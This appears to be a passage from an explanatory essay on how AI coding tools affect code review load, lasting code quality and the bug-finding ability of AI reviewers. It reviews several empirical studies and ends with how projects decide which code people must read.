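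A 6.5% increase in reviewing seems too small to explain a 19% drop in commits. For someone who reviews ten hours a week, it adds about 40 minutes. Newer contributors may have taken over work that core developers would otherwise have done, or each review may have become harder. The researchers also inferred exposure to Copilot from each project's programming language and did not observe who used it. The study's title is therefore stronger than its design supports, since fewer commits need not mean lower productivity.

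Evidence from companies is mixed. At the company with the doubling target, senior engineers' pull requests increased about as much as other engineers', even while review load was rising. But averages can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Newman and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees from those who commented on the most pull requests, and these interviewees complained about authors who repeated mistakes or passed review comments straight to an agent. Respondents to the random survey said such problems were uncommon but had become slightly more common. The researchers suggest the difference may come from who was in each sample.

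Review is also one of the main ways junior engineers learn a system, and 62% of survey respondents said it now felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". If this continues, fewer juniors may learn enough to be useful reviewers, and seniors would find it harder to share the load.

### Studies of lasting quality

Three studies measured what happened to the code itself.

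| Study | Tool and period | Effect on output | Effect on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Miller and colleagues (2025) | Cursor, 2024–2025 | 29% more lines added on average, but no gain after two months | Warnings +30%, complexity +42% |
| Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), projects new to AI | Agents, 2025 | 36% more commits | Warnings +18%, complexity +35% |
| The same study, projects already using an AI editor | Agents, 2025 | 4% more commits, possibly chance | Warnings +17%, possibly chance; complexity +35% |
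| Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) | Mostly autocomplete and chat, late 2024 | 31% less time on the first task | No detectable difference for the next developer |

The Cursor study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, identified 806 open-source projects by the configuration files that Cursor users had added, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects without such files. In a difference-in-differences analysis, lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month after adoption. The number of SonarQube warnings stayed higher for the rest of the period, as did code complexity, a score that rises as code gains branches and conditions.

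More code brings more complexity, so the researchers used a second model that adjusted for codebase growth. In this model, Cursor raised complexity by 9% and had no clear effect on warnings. Much of the lasting increase may therefore come from projects having more code, which still means more work for maintainers.

The researchers also tested whether complexity caused the speed gain to fade. Complexity slowed later work, but too little to explain the fade. They write that doubling complexity cuts the lines added afterward by 64.5%, but their coefficient (−0.718 on a logarithmic scale) implies a cut of 39% (2^−0.718 = 0.61). At that rate, the 42% rise in complexity they measured would cut lines added by about 22%, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think some developers stopped using Cursor, because the gain persisted in months when people were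 still editing their Cursor files. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the pattern may differ in companies. At Microsoft in 2026, the gain from newer agents lasted for the four months of the study.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* applied a similar method to projects that had accepted at least ten pull requests from agents, most of which had started doing so between April and June 2025. Agents brought lasting gains in speed only to projects where they were the first AI tool. The 167 projects that had already used AI editors made about 24% fewer commits than expected six months after adopting agents, although complexity rose as much in them as in the other projects. But complexity in that group was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the AI editors or some other change must account for part of the increase. The comparison also relied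 on only 92 similar projects.

*Echoes of AI* tested more directly whether AI-assisted code is harder to build on. Borg and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others without one. In the second phase, new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without using AI. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original solution was written with AI.

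The second phase is a randomized trial, so its result is the strongest evidence on this question. However, it covers only one further change to a small application, and each first-phase developer had written only one feature, so complexity that accumulates over months would not appear. The researchers also completed the experiment before agents became common, and with most of the assistance used, a person still chose each piece of code. The trial therefore shows that AI-assisted code isn't inherently harder to change, but not what happens when agents add hundreds of features that nobody reads closely. The findings are compatible if each piece of code is about as good as before but there is much more of it.

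Complexity may also matter less if agents make the later changes. In the experiment with clean and messy versions of the same code, Claude Code passed about the same number of tests on both versions. People would still have to understand the code when an agent fails or when they approve its work.

### Whether AI reviewers will remove the limit

AI might also review the code it writes, and then the number of human reviewers would no longer matter. In the latest test, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people had found the other half later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original pull requests and checked whether each bug was among the first five comments.

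| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people found after merging | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| People and Claude Opus 5 together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The figures for people result from how the researchers chose the bugs, so they don't measure human skill. Claude Opus 5 would have caught 64.2% of the bugs that were found only after merging, at about $3 and ten minutes per review. The two models came out only five months apart. On this evidence, a team that doesn't use an AI reviewer is letting through many bugs that it could catch cheaply.

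The test includes only bugs that someone eventually found, and it doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and a person has to decide which of them matter. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems experts found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

AI reviewers were also less likely to find bugs in large pull requests, which are hard for people to review too. They performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 further tasks from two very large repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone (compared with 46% in the open-source projects), and the rest required knowledge of other code or of the project. Better instructions may close some of this gap, since telling the AI to explore the repository more improved results by up to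 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%.

So far, AI reviewers don't seem to have made it easier to keep up with reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI to review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. The researchers think this is most likely because heavy review loads lead people to adopt AI. Few respondents had avoided AI review altogether, so we can't tell from the survey how well the people who used it would have kept up without it.

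Ronacher's objection would apply even if AI found every bug. A machine can't be held responsible for the code it ships, so as long as a person is responsible, that person has to understand the code. This is a strong argument where mistakes are serious, but a person can sometimes be responsible for code without reading every line. A manager answers for code that other people wrote, relying on tests, records and trust in the team. Ronacher recognises this possibility by comparing software to the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth moved from the weaver to the factory, but nobody has yet settled how that would work for software.

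In the meantime, some projects limit what comes in. Ronacher describes how Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, while more than 2,500 pull requests had piled up at another project, OpenClaw. Other teams choose which code a person should review. The developer at threedots.tech often doesn't read code that controls how a page looks, but insists on understanding anything that could cause an outage. Similarly, the online shop could let an AI reviewer approve changes to its dashboards and have someone who knows about the weekend restarts read every change to payments.
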